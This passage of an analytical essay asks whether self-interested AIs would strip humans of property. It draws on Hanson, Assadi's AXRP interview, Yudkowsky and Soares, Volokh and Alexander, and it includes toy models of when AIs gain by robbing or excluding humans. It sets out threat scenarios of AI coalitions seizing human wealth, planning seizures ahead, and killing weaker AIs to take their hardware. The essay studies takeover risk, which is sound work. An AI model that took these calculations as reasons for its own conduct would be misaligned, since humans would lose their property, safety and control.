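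Other results are mixed but mostly positive. Cooper and Van Huyck report that Giovanna Devetag (2005) started groups on a critical mass game, in which an action pays once enough players take it. Groups that coordinated well in that game later did better in one whose payoffs depended on the lowest choice. Roberto Weber (2006) found that small groups that had learned to coordinate kept doing so as they grew. But Van Huyck and colleagues (1991) found little transfer between two versions of a game whose payoffs depended on the median choice, and Timothy Cason and colleagues (2012) found that good coordination carried over from a median game to a lowest-choice game but not the other way.

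People can also put too much weight on a precedent. In one part of Cooper and Van Huyck's experiment, the target position that players had to match changed at random from round to round. Players gave an earlier round about the same weight whether its target was close to the current one or far from it, and they earned less than groups whose target stayed fixed. AIs that generalised this loosely might treat the exclusion of humans as a guide to cases that have little in common with it. But the players in these experiments were learning habits that helped everyone in the group, and none of them saw the group turn against a member.

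### How a practice spreads through similar cases

Steiner and Stewart (2008), in *Contagion through learning*, show mathematically how a practice can spread to cases quite unlike those where it began. Two players face a new situation in every period. Each estimates an action's payoff by averaging the payoffs it would have had in similar past situations. Steiner and Stewart write about investment, but the model can also describe robbery.

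Suppose two AIs meet a series of possible victims, each with a number θ that measures how tempting a target it is. If both AIs rob the victim, each gets θ. An AI that robs alone gets θ − 1, and an AI that holds back gets 0. Whatever the other AI does, robbing is better than holding back when θ is above 1 and worse when θ is below 0. When θ is between 0 and 1, robbing is better only if the other AI also robs, so robbing together and holding back together are both equilibria.

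Both AIs soon learn to rob victims with θ above 1. They then meet one with θ = 0.95. A quarter of past victims within 0.1 of this one had θ above 1, and the other AI joined in robbing those. If each AI judges by these past cases, robbery seems to pay 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20 on average, even if the other AI held back in the remaining three quarters. Both AIs therefore rob this victim, and that robbery becomes a precedent for robbing one with θ = 0.9.

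Restraint spreads in the other direction, starting with the parties that nobody would rob. The two processes meet where robbery would pay nothing on average if the other AI joined in half the time:

½θ + ½(θ − 1) = 0, so θ = ½.

If each AI looks only at very similar cases, the AIs end up robbing everyone above this threshold and sparing everyone below it, whatever they did at first. A victim with θ = 0.6 loses its property even if the AIs used to leave such parties alone. The threshold moves if the AIs weigh some comparisons more heavily than others. If three quarters of the weight goes to more tempting victims and one quarter to less tempting ones, the threshold falls to ¼ and more parties lose their property.

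A boundary can block this process if every player regards cases on one side as irrelevant to cases on the other. The line between humans and AIs could do this, but only if all the AIs draw it in the same place. Steiner and Stewart note that a practice can still cross a boundary when players sort cases differently. For example, one AI may class humans and obsolete AIs together as unproductive, and so extend robbery from humans to obsolete AIs. A second AI, which had always kept humans and AIs apart, has then seen an AI robbed and may treat that as a precedent for robbing other AIs.

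The process also needs many cases. Steiner and Stewart cite simulations of a related model in which behaviour settled after some hundreds of rounds when all the players started with the same action. AIs might see hundreds of disputes over property, but they would hardly vote hundreds of times on whether to exclude an entire kind. The model therefore fits a gradual spread of small thefts better than a single amendment. Its players also think only about the present round, whereas an AI that foresaw where the process led might refuse to take the first step.

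### Conventions in populations of language models

Language models can form conventions among themselves. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired models at random and asked each one to choose a name from a list of ten letters. Both models gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each model could see its five most recent rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger population. Groups of 24 copies of the same model nevertheless settled on a single letter, in most cases within about 15 rounds per model. Groups of up to 200 also settled on a single letter.

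Tests on single models did not always predict which option a population of them would settle on. In one experiment, copies of Llama 3.1 chose between the letters Q and M. A copy with no memory of earlier rounds chose M 50.8 percent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third round, the copies leaned towards M. A copy that had failed first with M and then with Q chose M next 84.8 percent of the time, while a copy that had failed first with Q and then with M chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time. Small asymmetries like this tipped whole populations towards M. Developers who tested AIs one at a time could therefore miss a preference that appeared only when the AIs responded to one another's history.

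Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a minority could overturn a convention. They took populations in which every member had seen only one letter in its recent rounds, and added agents that always used the other letter. With enough of these committed agents, the whole population switched. The share needed ranged from 2 percent in one Llama 3 population, or about one agent in 48, to 67 percent in a Llama 2 population. Some Llama 3.1 populations gave up the less favoured letter even when no committed agents were added. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25 percent.

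A few committed AIs might thus be able to overturn a rule protecting humans, or restore one. The number needed depends partly on which rule the population would drift towards anyway. The experiment provides no evidence about that, because the letters were equally valuable and no agent lost anything when the convention changed. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and each population used only one model.

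## The argument that excluding humans endangers weaker AIs

An early form of the argument concerned uploads, which are software copies of human brains. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson expected uploads to become productive in most trades and to copy themselves until wages fell close to the lowest any upload would accept. Many ordinary workers would lose their jobs. Hanson thought uploads and humans could still live in peace, and compared them to short and tall people. Short people could band together and kill everyone tall, but they know that blond people might be killed next, and then other groups that nobody can predict.

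Hanson returned to the idea in 2009, when readers of his blog worried that robots would exterminate humans. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he points out that everyone outside some small group could always agree to rob or kill its members. Workers could do this to retirees and stop supporting them. Such a plot is hard to organise, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. The first attack also makes the next one easier to organise, which gives every other small group more to fear. People who live and work among everyone else are especially hard to attack, because they hear about the plan early and can retaliate against whoever proposed it or suggest a different victim.

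Hanson concludes that robots would have no more reason to exterminate humans than people now have to exterminate retirees, as long as the robots gain power gradually and live under the same law as everyone else. In a later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, he recommends putting less emphasis on the difference between robots and humans, and having both use similar institutions to keep the peace.

Retirees are weak evidence for this conclusion. Most workers have parents or friends who have retired, and would not rob them even if it were safe. They also expect to retire themselves. AIs might feel nothing for anyone who has stopped working, so the comparison helps humans only if AIs expect to stop working too.

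### Alaska and the obsolete AI

Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states have the votes to amend the Constitution and the strength to win a war. He thinks affection for Alaskans is part of the answer, but that the main reason is that a total seizure would destroy everyone else's confidence that their own property was safe, as happened when the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry. People who kept their property would still have less to buy, because others would stop working and investing. In a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 48), he gives the example of a restaurant owner who doesn't clean the floors because he thinks someone may take the restaurant tomorrow.

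In this example, a trillion dollars split among more than 300 million other Americans comes to only about $3,000 each, so even a slight fear of further seizures would outweigh the gain. AIs could gain far more from robbing humans if humans still owned much of the world.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, had a different doubt, which was that an AI that does valuable work is in a very different position from a human who does none, whereas an ordinary American is enough like an Alaskan to easily imagine being next. Property rights encourage people to produce things, so a society could apparently lose very little by withdrawing those rights from those who produce nothing.

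Assadi answered with an example in which AIs come in three grades, from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. All three do useful work, while humans live on what they own. If the AIs rob the humans, the A AIs are left in the same position as the weakest of the twelve. Filan replied that the other AIs could easily tell the A AIs from humans, because the A AIs still work. But Assadi expects progress to eventually leave the A AIs living on their savings too, and a rule that lets those who don't work lose everything would then be bad for them.

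*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) makes a similar proposal, but Assadi notes that it assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. He thinks human property could be safe even if no AI ever wanted to hire a human again. His version therefore covers a more distant future, but it can't use demand for human labour as a straightforward reason for keeping humans alive.

Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

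1. AIs rely on common rules in order to own things, trade and invest.
2. They predict how others will treat them partly from how those others have treated someone else.
3. If AIs exclude humans, each AI will therefore think a further exclusion more likely.
4. AIs that together hold enough power to prevent the exclusion could be victims of a later one, or would suffer if their trading partners were.
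5. For those AIs, the added danger outweighs their share of what humans own.

If all of this is true, AIs that care only about themselves will still refuse to rob humans. Assadi does not claim this is certain. On AXRP, he put the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery at around 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they don't. He thinks much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI that outgrows everyone else very quickly.

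### A simple model

This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and equally strong AIs divide the rest. If the AIs split the humans' property evenly, each gains *h*/(1 − *h*) times what it already has. The earlier condition was that the added risk *p* must be below *g*/(1 + *g*). Substituting *h*/(1 − *h*) for *g* simplifies this to *p* < *h*, so excluding humans benefits the AIs when the added risk is smaller than the humans' share of wealth.

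Fear can also reduce what there is to own. Suppose that AIs invest less after the exclusion, and that this makes everything worth a fraction *d* less than it would have been. Since the AIs start with 1 − *h* of all wealth, the exclusion then pays only if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − *h*.

If *h* = 0.10, *p* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.06, the left side is 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.893 and the right side is 0.90, so the AI does slightly better by leaving humans alone. Neither the 5 percent risk nor the lost output would have deterred it on its own.

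If humans owned half of all wealth, the same AI would compare 0.893 with 0.50 and rob them. The model therefore suggests that humans are safer when they own less, which fits Hanson's remark that victims must own enough to be worth robbing. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property anyway, because they will earn higher wages and invest them. Humans might then be in the most danger while they are still rich but AIs can already overpower them.

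### Someone gains from every seizure

The model includes what an AI might lose in later exclusions but not what it might gain from them. Suppose twelve equal AIs have divided the humans' property, so that each owns a twelfth of everything. They then pick one AI at random, rob it and share the proceeds equally. Each AI has an 11 in 12 chance of escaping the robbery and owning one eleventh of all wealth, so its expected share is still 11/12 × 1/11 = 1/12. The same is true however many robberies follow. If a single AI ends up with everything, each of the twelve had a 1 in 12 chance of being that AI.

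An agent is risk-neutral if it cares only about the average amount it will get. Equal, risk-neutral AIs should therefore ignore the danger of later exclusions if those exclusions only move property around. The argument works only if the AIs dislike risk, the exclusions destroy wealth, or some AIs know they are more likely than others to be victims.

A risk-averse AI would accept less wealth on average in exchange for more certainty. For example, it might value wealth by its square root, so that four times as much wealth is only twice as good. The table applies this example to the twelve AIs when humans start with 10 percent of all wealth, and it shows wealth as a percentage of the total.

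| What the AIs do | Chance that an AI survives | Its wealth if it survives | Average wealth | Average value (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude nobody | 100% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.74 |
| Exclude only humans | 100% | 8.3 | 8.3 | 2.89 |
| Exclude humans and one AI | 92% | 9.1 | 8.3 | 2.76 |
| Exclude humans and two AIs | 83% | 10.0 | 8.3 | 2.64 |

These AIs would still rob the humans if they expected to lose only one of their own afterwards, but would refuse if they expected to lose two. An AI that valued every unit of wealth equally would rob the humans in either case. Assadi's paperclip maximiser may well be like this, since it values its thousandth paperclip as much as its first.

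Lost output can deter even a paperclip maximiser from robbing humans. Suppose each exclusion destroys 6 percent of the original wealth. If the twelve AIs rob only the humans, they end up with 94 percent, up from 90 percent. If they then rob one AI as well, only 88 percent is left, and on average the twelve would have done better to spare everyone. Excluding the humans therefore benefits the AIs on average only if it doesn't set a precedent for further exclusions.

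Strong and weak AIs disagree even more about the risk when the strong expect to share in later seizures. Suppose the A, B and C AIs each own 30 percent of all wealth and humans own the other 10 percent. The three groups rob the humans, and each ends up with 33.3 percent. There is then an even chance that the B and C AIs will rob the A AIs and split their property. The A AIs can expect to finish with 16.7 percent, down from 30, while the B and C AIs can each expect 41.7 percent. The prospect of a second seizure therefore gives the stronger B and C AIs another reason to rob the humans. Lost output would have to exceed 28 percent of all wealth to deter them, compared with 10 percent if they expected to rob only the humans.

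The case for sparing humans therefore depends on what the weaker AIs can do about the exclusion. They might be strong enough to block it, or the stronger AIs might need their work. The stronger AIs might also hold back if they expected newer models to surpass them.

### Would new rules cost the AIs much?

AIs already do some tasks far better than people and others much worse, so Assadi expects them to depend on humans for some time. Meanwhile they would earn wages, sign contracts and buy shares under human law. By the time human labour was worthless, AIs' savings would depend on that law, and he thinks they would be unable to abandon it.

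Assadi accepts that AIs could switch to the narrower rules that Yudkowsky and Soares describe on If Anyone Builds It. His argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they gained by switching.

How much AIs would lose by seizing human property would depend on how closely it was tied to their own. If humans mostly held company shares, AIs could cancel the shares overnight and the companies' machines would keep running. A seizure would do more damage if AIs had lent each other money with human property as security, since some of them would be left with bad debts. It would also be harder to carry out without harming AI owners if humans and AIs owned most companies jointly. This supports Hanson's advice to integrate robots into ordinary society, even if no robot feels loyal to its human neighbours. But AIs that planned a seizure years ahead could quietly sell whatever they expected to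 lose value.

### Do AIs have to judge each other by past conduct?

People often judge a stranger by how he has treated others because they cannot see his intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds to check for honesty. If existing AIs were too hard to read, they could redesign themselves so that others could verify their intentions. Two AIs could also oversee the construction of a third that both trust to represent their joint interests. This might take a lot of work, but being able to make agreements that nobody will break could be enormously valuable.

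An A AI with such tools could check directly whether the C AIs planned to rob it, so it would not need to study what they had done to humans. In the simple model, this could bring *p* down to zero, and excluding humans would then bring a net gain as long as the lost output *d* was smaller than the humans' share *h*. Humans could not join these agreements if, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect, people could not tell an honest design for an AI from one built to cheat them.

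Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree, mainly because a party may be unable to prove its capabilities without giving away an advantage, or to guarantee that it will keep its word later. He thinks sharing source code would not solve this, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. An AI with a copy of a rival's weights, the numbers that determine how a network behaves, might still not know what the rival would do. He also thinks a party helping to build a joint enforcer, which he calls a treaty bot, could hide a back door in it. A less sophisticated party might be unable to design such a bot or inspect it properly. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly.

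Assadi conceded more on AXRP. When Filan pointed out that developers can keep a record of an AI's training data and look at all of its neurons, Assadi agreed that researchers already understand the insides of AIs better than neuroscientists understand brains. They also discussed whether an AI could accurately simulate another agent. Assadi said that before starting a business with someone, he would very much like to simulate that person in a thousand situations to see whether they would commit fraud. An AI that could do this would have much less need for its partner's history.

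Inspecting the C AIs' minds today does not show what will happen in thirty years. The A AI's danger comes later, when its work has become worthless and the C AIs may have changed or been replaced by newer models. It needs a commitment that will survive those changes, so a treaty bot would help it more than an inspection would, but a weaker party may be unable to check a treaty bot.

The dispute depends partly on how the ability to detect deception varies with intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that there may be a natural group of minds skilled enough to identify and reject anyone who tries to cheat them, and think it extremely unlikely that humans belong to it. If every AI belongs to it, AIs can guarantee one another's safety and leave humans out. But a weak AI might be no better than humans at judging a much stronger AI's plans. It would then have to rely on the stronger AI's past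 behaviour, including its treatment of humans. Nobody has shown whether minds above some level of skill become impossible to cheat.

### Would the first exclusion make a second easier?

While the law protects everyone, an AI that wants to rob someone has to find allies without alarming those who would resist. Each AI it approaches may report the plan, and those who listen risk punishment too. Once an exclusion has succeeded, everyone knows which AIs took part. The next organiser can go straight to them, and each of them has more reason to expect the rest to join. This plausibly explains why Hanson thinks a first attack would make later ones easier.

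An AI would still be harder to rob than a human. Even an A AI might hide its property, damage its attackers or find a protector among the B AIs. Excluding humans would show only that the stronger AIs can act together against a group that cannot fight back. AIs might also regard humans as a special case if no equally clear line divided the AIs themselves.

Filan raised a more troubling possibility on AXRP, that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of trying to rob humans even if doing so were irrational for all of them. Among 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is 39 percent (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). If one did, the others would have less reason to hold back, because confidence in property would already have begun to fall. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

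The expectation that robbery spreads protects humans by giving each AI a strong reason not to be the first to rob anyone. But if someone else commits the first robbery and the AIs fail to stop it, the same expectation gives each AI a reason to arm itself and take what it can before others do. The argument therefore gives more support to the claim that AIs would not *decide* to exclude humans than to the claim that a mistake could not lead to the same result.

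It also offers less protection against small losses. Assadi thinks that humans might one day lose part of their property in a conflict with AIs, and does not expect wars and revolutions to end. A special tax on idle owners might cause little alarm if people had long been used to taxes. AIs could raise it a little each year without ever voting on whether humans should lose their protection.

### Will every AI become obsolete?

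Filan pointed out that the example of the A AIs depends on progress continuing after humans have stopped working. He found this plausible, but thought that AI design might eventually reach a limit, after which the best AIs would have no successors to fear. Assadi answered that economies can change even when technology does not. For example, the AIs best at making one fashionable toy may be bad at making the next. He also suggested that AIs might choose to retire, but he did not want to rely on this, since developers would be unlikely to deliberately build workers that want to stop working.

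AIs might avoid obsolescence by upgrading themselves, in which case a rule excluding those who don't work would never affect them. Assadi asked why humans could not do the same. Filan thought that AIs would be easier to improve, because designers can plan for upgrades from the start, whereas human brains did not evolve to be upgraded. Filan seems to have the better of this exchange, because if humans found it harder to keep up, AIs that could keep upgrading would have little to fear from such a rule. But some AIs may not be worth upgrading. If it is cheaper to train a new model than to improve an old one, old models will fall behind however easy they are to modify.

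An AI that expects to become obsolete could also spend everything before its work loses its value, which people planning for old age can rarely do. A paperclip maximiser might turn its savings into paperclips while others still needed its work, leaving little to steal. Even an AI that kept its savings might care very little about a distant loss. If it discounts future wealth by 5 percent a year, a loss in fifty years counts for less than a tenth as much as the same loss today.

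Fear would still make everyone poorer, because AIs that rush to spend their savings are not investing them. But in the simple model, the danger would then come less from *p*, the risk of losing everything, and more from *d*, the lost output. That matters because the strongest AIs would also suffer from *d*.

### Refusing to work

Assadi thinks that even if the strongest AIs are sure nobody will ever rob them, they could still lose by excluding humans, because they employ and trade with weaker AIs. The weaker AIs might refuse to work, in what he calls a general strike, or might demand higher wages because they could no longer count on keeping what they earned.

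Filan imagined a workforce made up of 60 percent strongest AIs and 40 percent weaker ones, with humans doing no work. Suppose that each group's share of output matches its share of the workforce. If fear caused the weaker AIs to produce 15 percent less, total output would fall by 6 percent (0.40 × 0.15). In the simple model, that value of *d*, combined with a 5 percent risk, was just enough to make robbing humans unprofitable. Without the risk, the strongest AIs would still gain from robbing humans who owned 10 percent of all wealth, because 0.94 is more than 0.90. The weaker AIs would then have to cut their output by more than a quarter to deter the strongest AIs.

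A strike is itself a coordination problem, because an AI that kept working while the others stopped would be in great demand and could probably charge more. The slower decline in effort is more plausible because it requires no agreement. Each AI would invest less in whatever it thought it might lose.

Filan's main objection was that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and use their computers to run copies of themselves. People who conquer a territory cannot fill it with copies of themselves, so AIs might find conquest more tempting than people do. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land. Weaker AIs that expected an attack could destroy the machines they ran on and leave nothing to steal. Filan thought that owners would protect computers better as they became more valuable, but Assadi thought people had put less effort into guarding each machine as computers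 became cheaper. Both accepted that the question was open.

Assadi had another reply that does not depend on sabotage. Some jobs are so simple that using a very large model for them would be wasteful. If the best economy always needs small models for repetitive work, attackers gain little by killing the present ones and taking their property, since they will have to build more. The new models would also know what had happened to the old ones. But this protects small models only while their work is useful, and obsolete models are the most at risk.

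The strongest AIs could also try to buy the weaker ones' consent. In the example with three groups, the B and C AIs might let the A AIs have everything taken from humans. The A AIs would then own 40 percent of all wealth instead of 30, so they could accept up to a 25 percent chance of losing it all. But the B and C AIs would gain nothing at first, so the A AIs would have good reason to ask why the B and C AIs had offered the deal.

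## Whether "agents of my kind" is a stopping point

A weak AI that accepts a share of property seized from humans needs some reason to think its own property will not be taken next. The line between humans and AIs could be that reason. If everyone can see that humans differ from all the AIs, and no equally clear line divides the AIs themselves, onlookers may treat the seizure as a special case and not expect another.

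A clear line would also make the first seizure easier to organise. If every AI expects the others to side with their own kind, an organiser can look for allies openly, and an AI that objects may be punished instead of the organiser.

### The farmer and the hen

Yudkowsky and Soares write on If Anyone Builds It that an AI that robbed humans would most likely not look like a thief to other AIs. They compare it to a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. His neighbours don't see him as a thief, so they don't start locking their doors.

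But the hen never owned her eggs under the neighbours' law, so the man broke no rule by taking them. In the case of the twelve AIs, the humans own their property under the same law that protects the AIs, and some AIs will have bought land or shares from them. Suppose hens had held the deeds to a village's barns for a century and had sold some to farmers. If the farmers then voted to cancel the hens' deeds, a farmer who had bought his barn from a hen might well worry about his own deed. The example of the hen's eggs better describes AIs built long after the vote, who have never known humans to own anything.

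Property rights make a society richer, but one group can do even better under rules that protect its members and let them rob outsiders. To maintain such rules, the group needs enough force and a marker that lets its members act together against outsiders without turning on each other. Race was such a marker in American slavery, which lasted for generations alongside secure property for whites. The difference between an AI and a human is at least as easy to see as race.

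But a visible marker doesn't always decide who sides with whom. Germany and Britain fought each other in two world wars, and both had allies from other continents. An AI that was losing to a rival might want humans on its side if they still had money, land or votes to offer. A system of property also becomes more useful as more parties join it, which gives AIs a reason to keep humans in. Both reasons weaken as humans have less to offer.

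### When a line can halt a slope

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) explains how a focal point can stop a series of small concessions. Alexander imagines that someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder, and repeats the offer each time he accepts. Gandhi might sensibly take five pills, collect $5 million and remain 95 percent as peaceful. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already less reluctant to murder than the original. If every version of him is willing to lose another 5 percentage points, he will go from 95 to 90 and then to 85, and end up killing everyone he meets.

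Gandhi can avoid this by committing himself in advance. He could swear to stop at 95 percent, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The friend matters because, once Gandhi is at 95 percent, he will want to move the fence to 90.

The AIs voting on a second exclusion would also differ from those that voted on the first. They would be richer, having profited from a seizure, and some would be newer models. Even if every AI sincerely meant to stop at humans, a weak AI would need something to hold later voters to that limit, as Gandhi's friend held Gandhi to his.

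In another of Alexander's examples, a man wants to stop playing a computer game at midnight. Ten more minutes always seem harmless, and no later time stands out as much as midnight, so he does better to see his choice as stopping then or playing all night. For the twelve AIs, "protect everyone" is a stopping point like midnight. They disagree about whether "protect all AIs" would be another one or would be as arbitrary as ten past twelve.

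Alexander also imagines a country where 49 percent of people are atheists who hate religion and 51 small religions have 1 percent each. The Zoroastrians go along with a ban on the Taoists, and later with bans on the Sikhs and the Jains. The atheists now outnumber the remaining believers by 49 to 48 and can ban Zoroastrianism too. Each ban removes some people who would have resisted the next. The example gives weak AIs a reason to defend humans only if humans could help them in return, because excluding people with no power leaves the weak AIs with as many defenders as before.

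Some exceptions do hold. Parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years, and Alexander thinks people there have been content with the ban. He suggests that tradition has made some exceptions into new focal points, while others are so obvious that everyone except those affected will allow them without fearing that they will be next. A new AI-only norm would have no tradition behind it, so it would have to rely on being obvious.

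### How one exclusion could ease the next

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will take a decision you oppose. This can happen even when the two decisions are logically distinct, because other people may not draw the line where you do.

One decision can make another cheaper. In Volokh's example, 20 percent of voters oppose street cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want cameras with it. Thirty percent of each of the last two groups think any cameras would cost too much. A proposal for simple cameras gets 56 percent of the vote, while one that included face recognition from the start would get only 42 percent. Once the cameras are up, the objection about cost disappears, and 60 percent vote to add face recognition.

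To seize human property, AIs would need a procedure for cancelling titles, a list of who owned what, and some means of enforcement. They could reuse much of this against other AIs. Reusing it would save less effort if AIs could hide their assets better than humans could.

People may also find the halfway position unfair. The following example, with invented numbers, adapts Volokh's reasoning to a society of 100 AIs that needs 55 votes to change its law.

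| Number of AIs | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Protect only those who work | Protect all AIs | Protect everyone |
| 12 | Protect all AIs | Protect everyone | Protect only those who work |
| 20 | Protect everyone | Protect only those who work | Protect all AIs |
| 20 | Protect everyone | Protect all AIs | Protect only those who work |

The law starts by protecting everyone. A proposal to protect only those who work would get 48 votes and fail. A proposal to protect all AIs but no humans gets 60 and passes. A further proposal to drop the AIs that have stopped working then gets 68 and also passes. Even if every AI could still vote, a return to protecting everyone would get only 52 and fail. The 12 AIs that wanted to exclude humans and nobody else end up with the rule they like least. They could have prevented this by voting against excluding humans.

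Everyone in this society knows who is an AI, but the boundary between AIs and humans still fails to hold. It fails because the third group sees no good reason to protect idle AIs once idle humans have lost their protection. If these 20 AIs still wanted to protect at least all AIs, the second proposal would get only 48 votes and the exclusions would stop. So a clear boundary is a stopping point only if enough of the AIs it protects also think it is worth defending.

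The need for enforcement might be more dangerous. Volokh points out that some people who dislike a ban will still support harsh penalties once it is law, because they would rather see the law enforced than ignored. If humans were excluded, a few AIs might shelter people or hold property for them. Other AIs could then propose that anyone who helps humans should lose protection too. Excluding humans would then have led directly to excluding some AIs, without anyone having to doubt that they were AIs.

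Laws can also change attitudes. People often take legality as a sign that something is right, especially if the question is complicated and they trust the lawmakers. They may also forget why a law was passed, which lets later campaigners cite it in support of a different principle. In the example where three rules all fit the exclusion of humans, an official statement that the exclusion was meant to cover only humans slightly reassured a weak AI. The statement would do less to restrain new AIs that knew the law but not the debate behind it.

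Volokh describes two more ways an early success can help a campaign. People may ignore a change because it is small, even when many small changes add up to a large one. A victory can also give a movement momentum, because politicians think it is likely to win again. An AI that had led the first exclusion could expect others to take its next proposal more seriously.

The first decision may also change who has power. Volokh's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* gives the example of letting noncitizens vote, which could lead to later decisions that favour noncitizens. Humans in the case of the twelve have no force to lose, but their property could buy a great deal of force. If the strongest AIs took most of that property, they might then be able to overpower neighbours they couldn't overpower before.

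Volokh thinks slippery slopes are unlikely when voters are fully rational, have unlimited time, and all prefer the compromise to the opposite extreme. Advanced AIs might come close to meeting the first two conditions, which would make them less likely to overlook small changes or to mistake what is legal for what is right. But even without making any mistakes, they could find a second seizure easier than the first, punish AIs that sheltered humans, or use their new wealth against weaker neighbours.

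He also explains how a guarantee can prevent a slippery slope. Gun owners who fear that registration will lead to confiscation might accept registration if the constitution protected their right to own guns. By the same reasoning, a firm guarantee that no AI would ever be excluded would make weak AIs *more* willing to rob humans. But the AIs offering this guarantee would have just broken a similar one, so a weak AI would want to know who could enforce it.

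### Is "my kind" a single line?

The phrase "agents of my kind" can stand for several rules, which differ only in how they sort agents other than ordinary humans and ordinary AIs. The table shows how an AI might sort some of these harder cases under four of the rules.

| Case | Runs on a computer | Was never human | Shares my goals | I can check its mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of me that works with me | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
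| A copy of me that works for a rival | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| An earlier version of me | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Probably |
| A rival developer's model | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not | Perhaps |
| A human upload | Yes | No | Perhaps not | Perhaps |
| A human who thinks partly with AI implants | Partly | No | Perhaps not | Partly |
| An AI that I helped to build jointly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

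Copying makes AIs hard to count. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the idea of an individual AI soon breaks down, and they count any number of instances as one AI if all of them work towards the same end. Under that definition, two identical copies with opposed goals are two AIs. If the twelve instead gave every copy an equal share of human property, an AI could increase its share by running more copies. The twelve would therefore need a rule about copies before they could divide the property.

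AIs could also be divided by developer or version. Each model usually has a name, a known maker and a release date, so "protect only models from our developer" and "protect only models released since last year" are nearly as easy to state as "protect only AIs". But the AIs must also expect each other to back a rule for it to be a focal point. One developer's models might be too few to impose the first rule. The second could appeal to every new model, but it would leave older ones unprotected.

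An upload runs on the same kind of machine as an AI and might do the same work, but it began as a person. If AIs protect uploads, humans can gain protection by uploading themselves, so the new norm excludes humans mainly for having biological bodies. If AIs exclude uploads, they show that running on a computer is not enough to keep an agent safe. Hybrids are also hard to classify. AIs could count a person with implants as human because of her body, or as an AI because a computer does most of her thinking.

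The boundary could instead separate the parties that jointly build an AI from everyone else. Suppose the four strongest AIs build a treaty bot that protects only the parties that helped build it and can inspect it. A weaker AI that had no part in its design would be an outsider, in much the same position as a human.

These cases do not make the line useless. Ordinary humans are clearly not AIs, so AIs could rob them while leaving uploads and hybrids alone. The borderline cases matter more if the uploads and hybrids own a lot or have powerful AI friends. They also matter if some body has to decide who counts as an AI, because it could use that power against AIs. For example, it could declare an old, simple model to be mere software, and the strongest AI might also see that model as more like ordinary software than like itself.

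### Three alternatives to protecting everyone

Assadi considers three obvious rules that might replace the present system of property: rights for a single superintelligence, rights for agents with superhuman skill at coordination, and rights for all AIs simply because they are AIs.

He thinks the first is unlikely because it would require one AI to leave everyone else behind very quickly. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth model this with a number *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If *r* is above 1, AIs that improve their own software can set off an explosion of progress, and if it is below 1, the improvement fizzles out. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has recently been above 1. But researchers made their recent software gains while their supplies of computing power and data were also growing, and during a fast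 explosion the AIs would have only the chips they already had. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10 percent.

Assadi's reply to the second alternative is that organisations of very unequal sophistication mostly leave each other's property alone. Amazon is far better at coordination than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet the man is safe from Amazon. The comparison has a weakness, because courts and police would punish Amazon for robbing him, and Amazon couldn't overpower them. Assadi's other reply seems stronger. If AIs differ widely in their skill at coordination, no obvious cut-off separates those with enough skill from those without, so a rule based on skill would lack a natural stopping point.

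The third alternative does have an obvious cut-off. Assadi answers that most natural divisions do not lead to war, and that wars seldom become wars of extermination. He asks why AIs would unite against humans when they could form mixed coalitions with humans, or split into rival AI coalitions once humans had nothing to offer. He also thinks that present AIs' culture is not especially alien, and finds most leading models' values closer to his own than the average person's.

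The record of past wars is only partly reassuring. Many natural divisions stay peaceful because each side could damage the other in a fight, but the humans in the case of the twelve could do no damage, so robbing them would not require a war. Rivalry between AI coalitions might not protect them either, since the coalitions could agree to divide human property before settling their own dispute.

Assadi thinks that denying AIs any rights would itself make the line between AIs and humans stand out. Enslaved people who revolted have sometimes killed free people indiscriminately, because the law had already divided everyone into two groups. He concludes that giving AIs rights is the most natural way to avoid this. Whether it worked would depend largely on how lawmakers did it, since a separate code for AIs would still require every court and registry to record who was an AI.

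### Do language models prefer their own kind?

Some experiments suggest that language models already favour work by other models. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave models two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and asked which product to choose, showing each pair in both orders. With one version of the instructions, GPT-4 chose the product described by GPT-4 in 88 percent of cases. Mixtral-8x22B, a model from another developer, did so in 95 percent of cases, and the small Qwen1.5-4B in 53 percent. Human research assistants, who did not know who wrote each description, preferred GPT-4's in 28 percent of cases.

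The results for scientific papers were less clear. GPT-4 preferred abstracts written by GPT-4 in 77 percent of cases, but the human assistants also preferred them in 60 percent, so the models may partly have been responding to better writing.

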